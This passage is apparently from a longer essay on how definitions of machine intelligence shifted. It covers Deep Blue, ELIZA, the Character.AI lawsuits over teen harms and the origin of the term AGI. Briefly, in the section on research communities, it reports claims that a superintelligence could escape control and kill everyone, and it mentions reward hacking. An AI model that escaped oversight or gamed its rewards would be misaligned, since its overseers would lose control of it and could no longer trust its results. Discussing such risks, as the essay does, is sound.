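By Hofstadter's 1979 standard, a machine that could beat Kasparov should have been generally intelligent, and he would have had reason to be frightened in 1997. Reclassifying chess spared him that fear. But under his 1996 standard, he expected to be frightened by machines that could produce music or literature, and he was, much as he had predicted, when programs began to write poetry. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023) notes that he had been expressing similar fears in private since at least 2014, although he later criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 energetically in public.

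He attributed his fear more to the pace of change than to definitions. He told Kim that he could accept machines succeeding humanity over hundreds of years, but that this was happening in a few years. His definition of thought affected his fear mainly by shaping how far away he believed thinking machines were.

Hofstadter also drew opposite conclusions from machines' success at chess and at writing. He decided that chess did not require thought, but that machines that wrote fluently were thinking to some degree, and that the human mind might be less complex than he had imagined. He treated the two differently because he had argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that symbols acquire meaning when they consistently track things in the world, and he now believed that the words of language models often did. Somebody who rejects that theory of meaning could repeat his 1996 argument about chess and say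 that writing doesn't require thought either.

### The case for giving up a failed proxy

Shannon was interested in chess because people who play it well can also learn, explain themselves and hold a conversation, so it was reasonable to expect a machine that played well to have at least some of those abilities. Deep Blue had none of them. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, pointed out that it could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It also did not learn from its games. Shannon had called the failure to learn from mistakes the chief weakness of such a machine in Scientific American in February 1950, and when a computer became the best player in the world 47 years later, it still had that weakness.

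Chess was a proxy for general intelligence, which is harder to measure, and the way Deep Blue won in 1997 showed that it was a poor one. Anyone who insisted then that Deep Blue must be generally intelligent, because an expert had once said that only general intelligence could play so well, would have been consistent but wrong, and would have raised a false alarm. Researchers who replace a benchmark once machines have solved it often have the same justification, that the way the machines solved it showed it was a poor proxy.

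John McCarthy, who had named the field, thought chess could have been a better proxy if researchers had used it differently. His *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), published in *Science* a month after the match, compared them to geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." Early programs had discarded unpromising moves, and one Soviet program could reject a move because it resembled one that had failed in a parallel position. Programmers later gave up both methods in favor of raw computing power. Programs also did not divide a position into parts and analyse them somewhat separately, as people do. McCarthy argued that people would play almost as well on a board 8 squares by 32 as on a normal one, but that the programs of the time could not search it deeply. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, so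 that programmers would have to find better ideas.

Drew McDermott, who taught AI, agreed in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that the machine was not really intelligent, because it was too narrow even to discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument, made by many commentators, that it showed no intelligence because it searched blindly through millions of moves. He replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, as the operations of single neurons presumably are not. A grandmaster may choose a move by comparing the position with 10,000 that he has studied. We call this insight because he is unaware of the comparisons, but we would call the same process blind in a computer because we could see each one.

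McDermott used the same comparison with flight as Hofstadter, but for the opposite purpose. To deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess, he wrote, is like denying that airplanes fly on the grounds that their wings don't flap. Hofstadter had compared thinking to flapping, a method that a machine can do without, while McDermott compared it to flying, a result that a machine can reach in its own way. McDermott considered Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, within an incredibly narrow area. His argument defeats the objection that the machine merely calculates, but it doesn't weaken the case against chess as a proxy for intelligence, because that case depends on what Deep Blue could not do.

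### Telling a correction from an evasion

A new criterion for intelligence is probably an honest correction if the person proposing it states it before any machine meets it, justifies it by something the last machine could not do, and accepts the result when a machine does meet it. Proposing a new criterion after every success, without ever saying what would count as intelligence, is probably an evasion. McDermott's argument rules out one common justification for a new criterion, that people can see how the machine succeeded.

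McCarthy passes this test easily. His *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989) already criticised brute-force search, and it also predicted that known techniques and better hardware could beat the world champion within ten years. He could hardly have invented the criticism to explain away a victory he expected. Hofstadter also passes, with some allowance for his public criticism of earlier language models. In 1996 he named music and literature as activities that require real thought, and he did not replace them with others when machines began to write.

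The philosopher John Searle told the New York Times in 1996 that human intelligence requires consciousness, and that a machine that beats us at chess matters no more than a pocket calculator that beats us at addition. He had published a book against mechanical thought before Deep Blue existed, so he was not changing his definition in response to its success. But no performance by a machine could meet his criterion, so it is useless for judging how capable machines are becoming.

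People who call machines intelligent can also revise their criteria. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell valued computer chess as an attempt to simulate human thought. By 1996 Simon admitted that he had not foreseen the role of brute force, but he still called Deep Blue's play thinking because the machine also discarded useless possibilities. This wider definition suited Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

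### Whether the redefinition delayed anything

Deep Blue posed no danger because it could only choose chess moves, and its victory did not bear out any warning of harm. If dismissing chess as calculation delayed concern about AI risk, it must have done so by making people slower to expect progress toward machines that might be dangerous.

Some commentators did connect computer chess with fear of machines. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, said after the 1996 match that people who feared machines "don't need to lose any sleep just yet". He also asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, at which AlphaGo later beat the best human players. Searle called Deep Blue a hunk of junk and the excitement and worry about it "crazy".

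IBM sold computers, so it had a commercial reason to encourage this view. McCarthy recalled in 1989 that the company had purged its AI research in 1959, perhaps partly because an executive thought the public might find AI threatening, though he admitted that a historian might correct him. In 1997 IBM answered "no" on its web pages about the match to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. *Deep Blue and human intelligence* quotes the IBM researcher Murray Campbell as saying, accurately, that there was "no psychology at work" in the machine.

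But people who rejected the redefinition had equally modest expectations. McDermott, who argued that Deep Blue had a small share of intelligence, saw "no big breakthroughs on the horizon". He described neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, as one more technique that appeared to work some of the time. Lack of evidence explains this caution better than any definition, since no program in 1997 could hold a sensible conversation. Hofstadter's belief that thinking machines were centuries away also came from his early experience of programming, decades before he changed his mind about chess.

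The redefinition may still have made it easier to miss what Deep Blue showed about forecasting. A year before the match, McDermott told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. McCarthy, who allowed for faster hardware, came much closer. Computing power had achieved what experts thought would take deeper ideas, and it might do so again elsewhere. Anyone who decided that chess had never required thought could treat the result as a fact about chess and leave other forecasts unchanged. Hofstadter seems to have done this in 1996, when he called Deep Blue's first win a watershed that had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent.

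## ELIZA and today's companion chatbots

Many people who watched Deep Blue play superbly and win concluded that it was not thinking. Three decades earlier, people at MIT had reacted in the opposite way to ELIZA, a much simpler program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in January 1966. ELIZA held typed conversations in English without understanding them, yet some users confided in it. Weizenbaum came to see this as dangerous because the program had no judgement. Companies now sell companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, partner or fictional character, and many of their users are teenagers.

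### How ELIZA produced its replies

Users typed to ELIZA on a typewriter connected to a shared IBM mainframe, and the program typed back. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program produced its replies. It searched each sentence for a keyword, and each keyword had its own rules. A decomposition rule is a template that splits the sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule builds a reply from some of those parts.

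One of his examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The keyword is "you" and the decomposition rule is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The rule cuts the sentence into four parts:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0 | YOU | 0 | ME |
| Sentence | It seems that | you | hate | me |

The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The 3 means "insert the third part here", so the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". Neither rule depends on the meaning of "hate", so the same two rules would turn "It seems that you frobble me" into "What makes you think I frobble you".

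When a template did not fit, the program tried the next one for that keyword. When a sentence contained several keywords, the program used the highest-ranked one. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who speak so generally usually have somebody particular in mind. The program replied, "Who in particular are you thinking of", which sounds perceptive because it reflects Weizenbaum's own insight. If the program found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or returned to an earlier remark that had contained the word "my". The largest dictionary anyone had tried held about 50 keywords.

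The keywords and rules formed a script, which users could replace without changing the program. The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. ELIZA seemed intelligent because its users made the same assumption about its replies.

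### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum opened his paper by describing what researchers now call the AI effect. Once somebody explains a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He wanted this to happen to ELIZA and said that few programs had ever needed it more, though programmers rarely argue that their own programs deserve less credit.

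Weizenbaum's explanation did not have the effect he hoped for. He reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Bender recounts from Weizenbaum's later book that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversation with the program, and that professional psychologists talked excitedly about using it to make therapy more widely available. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, other people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. The ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has, takes its name from reactions like these.

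These reactions to ELIZA are not equally good evidence that people misunderstood the program. Those who took it for a human being, or thought it understood English, held false beliefs about it. The secretary who asked for privacy while using it may not have, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without supposing that the diary understands them. Her request does show that she was willing to tell the program things she would not tell her employer, and for Weizenbaum's purposes that mattered more than what she believed about it.

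Bender attributes the effect to how people read. To make sense of a sentence, readers ask what its writer meant, which requires them to imagine a mind behind the words. They do this by reflex, even when a machine produced the words. Krašovec compares ELIZA's users to the audience at a puppet show, who respond to the puppets as if they were aware while knowing that they aren't. If either account is right, telling people that they are talking to a mere program may not stop them from confiding in it.

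### Weizenbaum's warning

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper already contained a short warning. He wrote that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgement worth trusting. "A certain danger lurks there," he added. He also proposed testing understanding by whether somebody could draw valid conclusions from what they were told, not by whether they could keep a conversation going. ELIZA failed this test because it discarded almost everything its users typed. Conversation had looked like good evidence of thought when Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, but it turned out to be a poor proxy, as chess later did.

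Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum turned the warning into a moral argument. In a passage that Bender quotes, he allowed that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, much as they can flip coins, but argued that people ought not to give them such tasks. He reasoned that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks "that demand wisdom". A person who confides in a program, or accepts its verdict, is relying on judgment it does not have.

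Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, pointed out that his book had set no limit on how intelligent a computer could in principle become, and had warned against concluding from present ignorance what computers could never do. He claimed that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so however intelligent it became, its intelligence would remain alien to some human concerns. He also feared that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects, an objection that would still apply if the machine understood them.

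Weizenbaum was replying to a hostile review by John McCarthy. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and told outsiders that a struggle over appointments at MIT was behind the book. In Gieryn's terms, McCarthy was accusing him of boundary-work. Weizenbaum called the MIT charge bizarre and absurd. McCarthy also thought one of the book's main points was that computers could not reason as powerfully as people, so he read a warning about misplaced trust as a denial of what machines could do.

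McCarthy was defending science as the way to knowledge, as well as his field and its sponsors. He objected to what he read as a claim that the Defense Department funded speech recognition research to listen to telephone calls. Weizenbaum said he had actually written that the sponsor saw the project as a step toward an automated battlefield, though he did believe governments would use the technology for snooping. The two men also disagreed about machine psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process.

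McCarthy was partly right. A program that helped people who could not get a therapist would do a great deal of good, and Weizenbaum offered no evidence that it would damage their view of themselves. But McCarthy's condition that the treatment must work also requires evidence, and a program's popularity does not show that it works. Other AI researchers were less hostile to the book. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976), who was at the same university as McCarthy, wrote that even readers who were not alarmed by the book could benefit from its challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

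### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched Character.AI in 2021. Its users exchange messages with chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Just over a year later, the company said investors valued it at $1 billion.

In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.ai, alleging that it was responsible for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families also sued, accusing the platform of giving their children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. Early in 2026 the company agreed to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

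A settlement ends a lawsuit without a court deciding whether the allegations are true, so these five cases did not establish whether the chatbots caused a death. Among a service's more than 20 million monthly users, some will die by suicide whether or not it contributes, so judging its role in each case requires knowing what the chatbot wrote, what else was happening in the young person's life, and what the company knew. After the lawsuits began, the company added pop-up messages directing users to mental health services, and in October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

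The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". In a court application the next day, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited high costs and possible liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators. By the company's own account, the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, but the bankruptcy is not evidence that their allegations were true.

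### Companions and loneliness

Lawsuits concern a handful of extreme cases. A study of ordinary use, published in November 2026 by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, all of them online. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Most were not isolated, since about 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12 per cent in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common.

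Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say their findings cannot show why. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else may lead to both. One possible common cause is the lack of a trusted adult outside the family. Young people without one were more likely to have no strong friendships of any kind, even after the researchers allowed for country, age, gender and how well they got on with their parents. An experiment that randomly assigned volunteers to use a companion or go without could separate these explanations. Loneliness is also a different outcome from the deaths and injuries in the lawsuits.

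The surveys are better evidence for Weizenbaum's premise that people will confide in a program. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes research by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults across 11 countries had an AI companion. Most of those who did said they could open up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members. This also counts against Krašovec's claim that the ELIZA effect was common when programs were weak and has become rare now that they are capable. He could reply that these users are only playing along, as people do with puppets, but they would still be confiding in a program.

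### Whether "it is only a chatbot" delayed protection

Weizenbaum published his warning in 1966 and expanded it in a 1976 book. Lawmakers recognized the concern in 2025, when Democratic senators began looking into the safety practices of Character.AI and similar apps. A fairer starting point for measuring any delay is 2022, when Character.AI says its platform became active, because for most of the nearly fifty years after the book there was no mass-market companion to regulate. The company announced its restriction on users under 18 about three years after the platform became active.

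Blaming a definition of intelligence for those three years would require a statement from someone who dismissed the danger because the program was not really intelligent. The company's dated statements instead emphasize entertainment. In 2025 its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNN that it was "doubling down on entertainment, doubling down on trust and safety". In its bankruptcy papers, the company described itself as an AI "entertainment platform". On 14 October 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company had marketed the product as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which quotes their notice, notes that it was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection to a sale. The claim about what the company knew remains an allegation.

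"Entertainment" describes what a product is for, not whether it thinks. The label can still place a product under looser rules, because societies regulate entertainment less strictly than medicine. A human therapist in the United States needs a licence, but no federal agency had to approve a companion app before teenagers could use it. Parents who heard the word may also have worried less, although nobody seems to have measured this.

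Weak regulation and commercial pressure explain the three years better. The company had raised $150 million, its product was expensive to run, and it was competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so it had strong reasons to keep its users talking and few rules to stop it. If the attorneys general are right that the company knew of the risks, a definition did not mislead it. Its main safety changes came after families sued. This timing does not prove that litigation forced the changes, but it fits that explanation better than a sudden change of mind about whether chatbots are intelligent.

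### Denying intelligence to expose a danger

The claim that a chatbot doesn't understand its users can be a reason to worry less about it or to be more careful with it. A company could use the claim to argue that its chatbot is a toy. Weizenbaum used it to argue that people should not bring their troubles to a program or let it make psychiatric judgments. Bender uses it similarly today when she argues that chatbots that take turns and call themselves "I" strengthen the illusion of a mind, and that companies profit from that illusion. For both of them, the danger is that the program seems to understand people when it doesn't, so their warnings depend on the claim that it isn't intelligent.

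The weakness of this approach is that the warning may no longer seem to apply if chatbots come to understand their users. Today's chatbots can draw conclusions from what users tell them, which was Weizenbaum's test in 1966, although some researchers hold that language models only imitate understanding. A companion that understood a lonely teenager well might be more dangerous than ELIZA if its makers designed it to hold the teenager's attention. With a different design, it might recognise distress and direct the teenager to help, which ELIZA could not do.

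Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that one of ELIZA's main purposes so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He suggested that a program meant for useful conversation would instead have to reveal what it didn't understand, so that people could see where its knowledge ended. Character.AI's chatbots often add descriptions of facial expressions and gestures to their replies.

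## The naming of artificial general intelligence and the division of risk research

Joseph Weizenbaum worried about people who believed that a program understood them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, and he introduced the labels "weak AI" and "strong AI". A small group of researchers later preferred the terms "narrow AI" and "general AI", because they wanted to return to the field's original goal. People who studied the dangers of AI also split roughly along this line, into two communities that seldom work together.

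### Weak, strong and narrow AI

Searle used "weak AI" to mean the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" to mean the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He attacked strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols. His written replies could pass for a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer following a program doesn't understand anything either. Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

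Searle's labels concern minds, not abilities. In his view, a machine that outdid people at every task would still fall short of strong AI if it understood nothing. Such a machine could do just as much harm as one that did understand. Other people soon used his terms differently. According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for something close to what people now call AGI, and contrasted it with "narrow AI". Kurzweil's distinction was based on how much a machine can do.

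By then most researchers were working on narrow systems. Wang (2007) writes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, that the early projects to build a general thinking machine all failed. In the 1970s and 1980s the mainstream turned to specific problems, partly because the general one had proved so hard. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis based on historical documents and interviews with 25 British specialists, attributes more of this shift to funders. Researchers had exaggerated what they could soon deliver, and investors wanted industrial or military products rather than artificial brains.

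Funders lost confidence in the mid-1970s and again in the early 1990s, during what researchers call AI winters. Galanos thinks the metaphor is misleading because work on applications continued throughout. Many of the specialists admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure money. The modest labels used in these periods were therefore both an honest response to failure and a way to attract funding. One drawback was that human-level AI became, in Wang's word, taboo.

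### A warning about war

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned about an arms race, and his main subject was the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that could build other products and copies of itself.

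Gubrud suggested that assemblers might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that started an hour before its rival would be four doublings ahead and have 16 times as many assemblers, as long as neither side had run out of materials. Each government would feel pressure to start first. Once the two sides' weapons were in close contact at sea and in space, each would also feel pressure to strike first.

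General intelligence mattered to Gubrud's argument because it would let a country run its factories and armies without people. He defined it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The danger he described comes from governments that distrust each other, and it would exist even if the machines always obeyed. Arthur Samuel's reply to Norbert Wiener, that a machine has no will of its own, would therefore not have addressed it.

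Goertzel learned of this paper some years after he began using the term. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at and above the human level. As he recalls in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, they wanted to collect fairly serious papers on how to make thinking machines. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence".

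Goertzel didn't love the name "artificial general intelligence" but thought it better than the alternatives. He objected to "strong AI" because Searle had already given it a particular meaning in philosophy, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built capable systems such as the chess program Deep Blue.

### How the name helped a small group

Each of Gieryn's three aims of boundary-work fits part of what followed. The new name excluded most AI research from the field's founding ambition. Wang reports that many who use the term regard AGI as simply the original AI, and added the "G" to separate it from problem-specific work that had "co-opted" the older label. But unlike the Edinburgh anatomists who shut out the phrenologist George Combe, this group had no power to deny anyone a post or a grant, and the mainstream regarded its members as eccentric.

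Autonomy was the more practical gain. About 40 researchers attended a workshop on AGI in 2006. The group held its own conferences from 2008, started a journal in 2009 and set up a society, because mainstream AI researchers did not widely accept its approach. Members could now have their papers judged by people who shared their aims.

The name also helped the field grow by borrowing authority. Goertzel liked its connection with the established term "AI" and with the g factor, which psychologists use to describe general intelligence in people. Large companies later began to present their results as steps towards AGI, which spread the idea far more widely than a workshop could. But the founders lost control of what the word meant, and Wang complains that many people now treat AGI and large language models as the same thing and don't know that other approaches exist.

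In 2010 the term "AGI" could still be awkward to say in public. An article carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes a talk that Demis Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, gave at a San Francisco conference that August. He began telling the audience that he would discuss approaches to building AGI, but stalled before saying the term. The writer suggests that he had just realised how ambitious it sounded, though he may simply have been nervous.

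The group's definition was a reasonable and useful correction. After Deep Blue, researchers needed a word for the breadth that it lacked. In 2007, Wang and Goertzel explained that an AGI need not solve every kind of problem, but must have the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience". The criterion's weakness is that potential is hard to test. A system that has achieved little could still qualify, and a critic would struggle to show that it didn't.

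### Two research communities

The distinction between narrow and general AI also came to separate kinds of danger. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AGI as a threat to human survival. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might turn out so well or so badly that researchers must work on its goals in advance. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built by current methods would escape control and kill everyone.

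AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Its researchers study systems already in use, such as face recognition, software that manages workers, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. When such a system does harm, they usually look for the causes of the harm in the society that built the system, including the historical inequalities it reproduces, while safety researchers more often look for a badly specified goal.

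Both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to adopt AI, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Money and rivalry helped keep them apart, but *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls it simplistic to attribute the divide to these alone.

The breadth of an AI system does not neatly determine the dangers it poses or which researchers study it. The war-gaming machine Wiener warned about was narrow. Much safety research concerns faults in ordinary systems, such as classifiers that altered images can fool, and ethics researchers now study chatbots, which are not narrow.

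Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorships were within one community, and that about 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two.

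The camps may be less separate than this suggests. The author network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, and 51 per cent of them had used keywords from both lists. Keywords can also separate researchers who study the same problem under different names. Ethics researchers tend to write about "transparency" and safety researchers about "interpretability", although both are trying to find out why an opaque program does what it does.

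The two communities criticize each other's work. Some ethics researchers argue that concentrating on unlikely catastrophes diverts talent, money and attention from people AI is already harming. Researchers have since begun to test this claim in experiments. Some engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to guide changes to a model.

### Policing who counts as serious

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how each field treats the other in print. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including many that had appeared only on the websites of laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each one from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the concerns of both. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. Leaving out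 19 papers whose full text was unavailable, the scores give four groups:

| Mode | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The disengaged papers make up 95.4 per cent of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but low scores cannot show refusal. A researcher writing about noisy training data may have had no reason to mention discrimination.

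The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons convincing.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some value in open confrontation because it can expose "the boundary work by which communities police legitimacy". They mean disputes over who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which conferences bring status, and which problems deserve funding or a place in policy. In Gieryn's terms, this is exclusion, since each side can present the other's work as less than proper research on AI risk, and money and influence depend on which side people believe.

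These disputes are partly about what machines can do. Some ethics papers argue that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that systems in use often lack. Some people on the safety side dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers". Confrontation in print is nonetheless rare, appearing in 1.48 per cent of ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of safety papers. It may be more common on social media, which the study did not cover.

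The 163 papers outside the disengaged group seldom rejected the risks or remedies they discussed. Another language model recorded 1,254 discussions of a particular risk or remedy in these papers, and classed about 71 per cent as endorsing it and only 1.36 per cent as contesting it. The two fields seem to disagree more about which dangers should come first than about which exist.

### The case against the concept

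Critics of the term AGI make several arguments. One comes from *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) and starts from the idea that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning it both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it, so anyone who defines AGI must decide which abilities are worth having.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence differ widely in what they require of a machine. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, the Google DeepMind framework, leaves out physical tasks. A program could do well on one of these standards and fail another, and no experiment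 could show which standard was right.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart do not regard this as a flaw in the definitions. They object when people present a political choice as a technical one, and when only large companies make it. They also repeat an old criticism of the g factor, though Goertzel had counted its link with AGI as a strength. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this does not prove that a single general ability is the cause.

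A larger group took the argument further in Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They list six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they have the same goal;
- bad science, because a vague claim is hard to refute and researchers can read many different results as support for it;
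- a pretence of neutrality, in which people treat social choices as purely technical;
- a "goal lottery", in which money, fashion or luck decides what researchers pursue;
- "generality debt", in which people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for;
- normalised exclusion, in which other disciplines and communities have little say in the goals.

As an example of the lottery, they cite the decades when researchers neglected deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, while industry invested in programs built from experts' rules. They want researchers to replace the single goal of AGI with several specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them.

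They also argue that AGI is an illusion that distorts governance, because officials end up planning for a machine that nobody can describe. They quote Mueller, who in 2024 called AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes", and a United Nations advisory body, which warned that difficulty telling hype from reality can favour large AI companies over policymakers and the public.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, make the political charge most strongly, calling the term a vague signifier that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. For example, they report that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said people need not worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They argue that promises of AGI also helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in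 its funding bill. They advise readers who hear anyone talk of AGI's promise or threat to ask which social problems that person wants to hide.

That is a sensible question, but a claim that suits the speaker may still be true, as with Tyndall's descriptions of science. Hanna and Bender quote no legislator who supported the ban because of AGI, so that link remains a suspicion. They also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Chatbots do produce their output by prediction, but this doesn't limit them to one task. Wang notes that language models show astonishing ability in many domains.

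### Studying a machine before it exists

The critics' case is stronger against AGI as a research goal than as a subject of risk research, because people who study risk may need to think about a dangerous machine before anybody has built one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe safety research as mainly anticipatory, and found that only safety researchers tried to imagine the world after AGI arrives. If a danger could appear quickly and be hard to reverse, researchers who waited for a working example would have little time to respond.

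In his 1997 paper, Gubrud admitted that there was no race to build assemblers and that nobody was close to building them, but he could still explain why a race might start and why it would be hard to stop. He didn't have to settle what intelligence is, because his argument needed only machines able to replace people in factories and armies. A reader who disliked the phrase "general intelligence", which Wiener had managed without, could have struck it out and followed the reasoning just as well.

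The term "AGI" is therefore most useful when the writer goes on to name the abilities it stands for, which is close to the specificity that Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues ask for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* moved in this direction by breaking safety researchers' worries into five technical problems. Roytburg and Miller recount that these included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. Researchers could study such problems in existing programs and argue about AGI separately.

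The kind of institution Gubrud wrote about has since taken up his subject. In September 2025 the research organisation RAND published Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likewise wrote about the consequences of human-level machines before there was any agreement that such machines existed.

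The RAND publication came 28 years after Gubrud's warning. Most of that delay was probably due to a lack of evidence, since neither assemblers nor broadly capable AI existed in 1997. The taboo on human-level AI may have added to it, because a defence analyst who thought the idea of such machines eccentric would have had little reason to read about their use in war. Confirming this would require a statement from an analyst who set the danger aside for that reason.

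Wang says that the researchers who adopted the name AGI have included talks on AGI safety in their meetings since the beginning, though most of them expect the technology to benefit humanity. Wang believes that solving the remaining safety problems requires faster AGI research.

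## Go and the official reports of 2016

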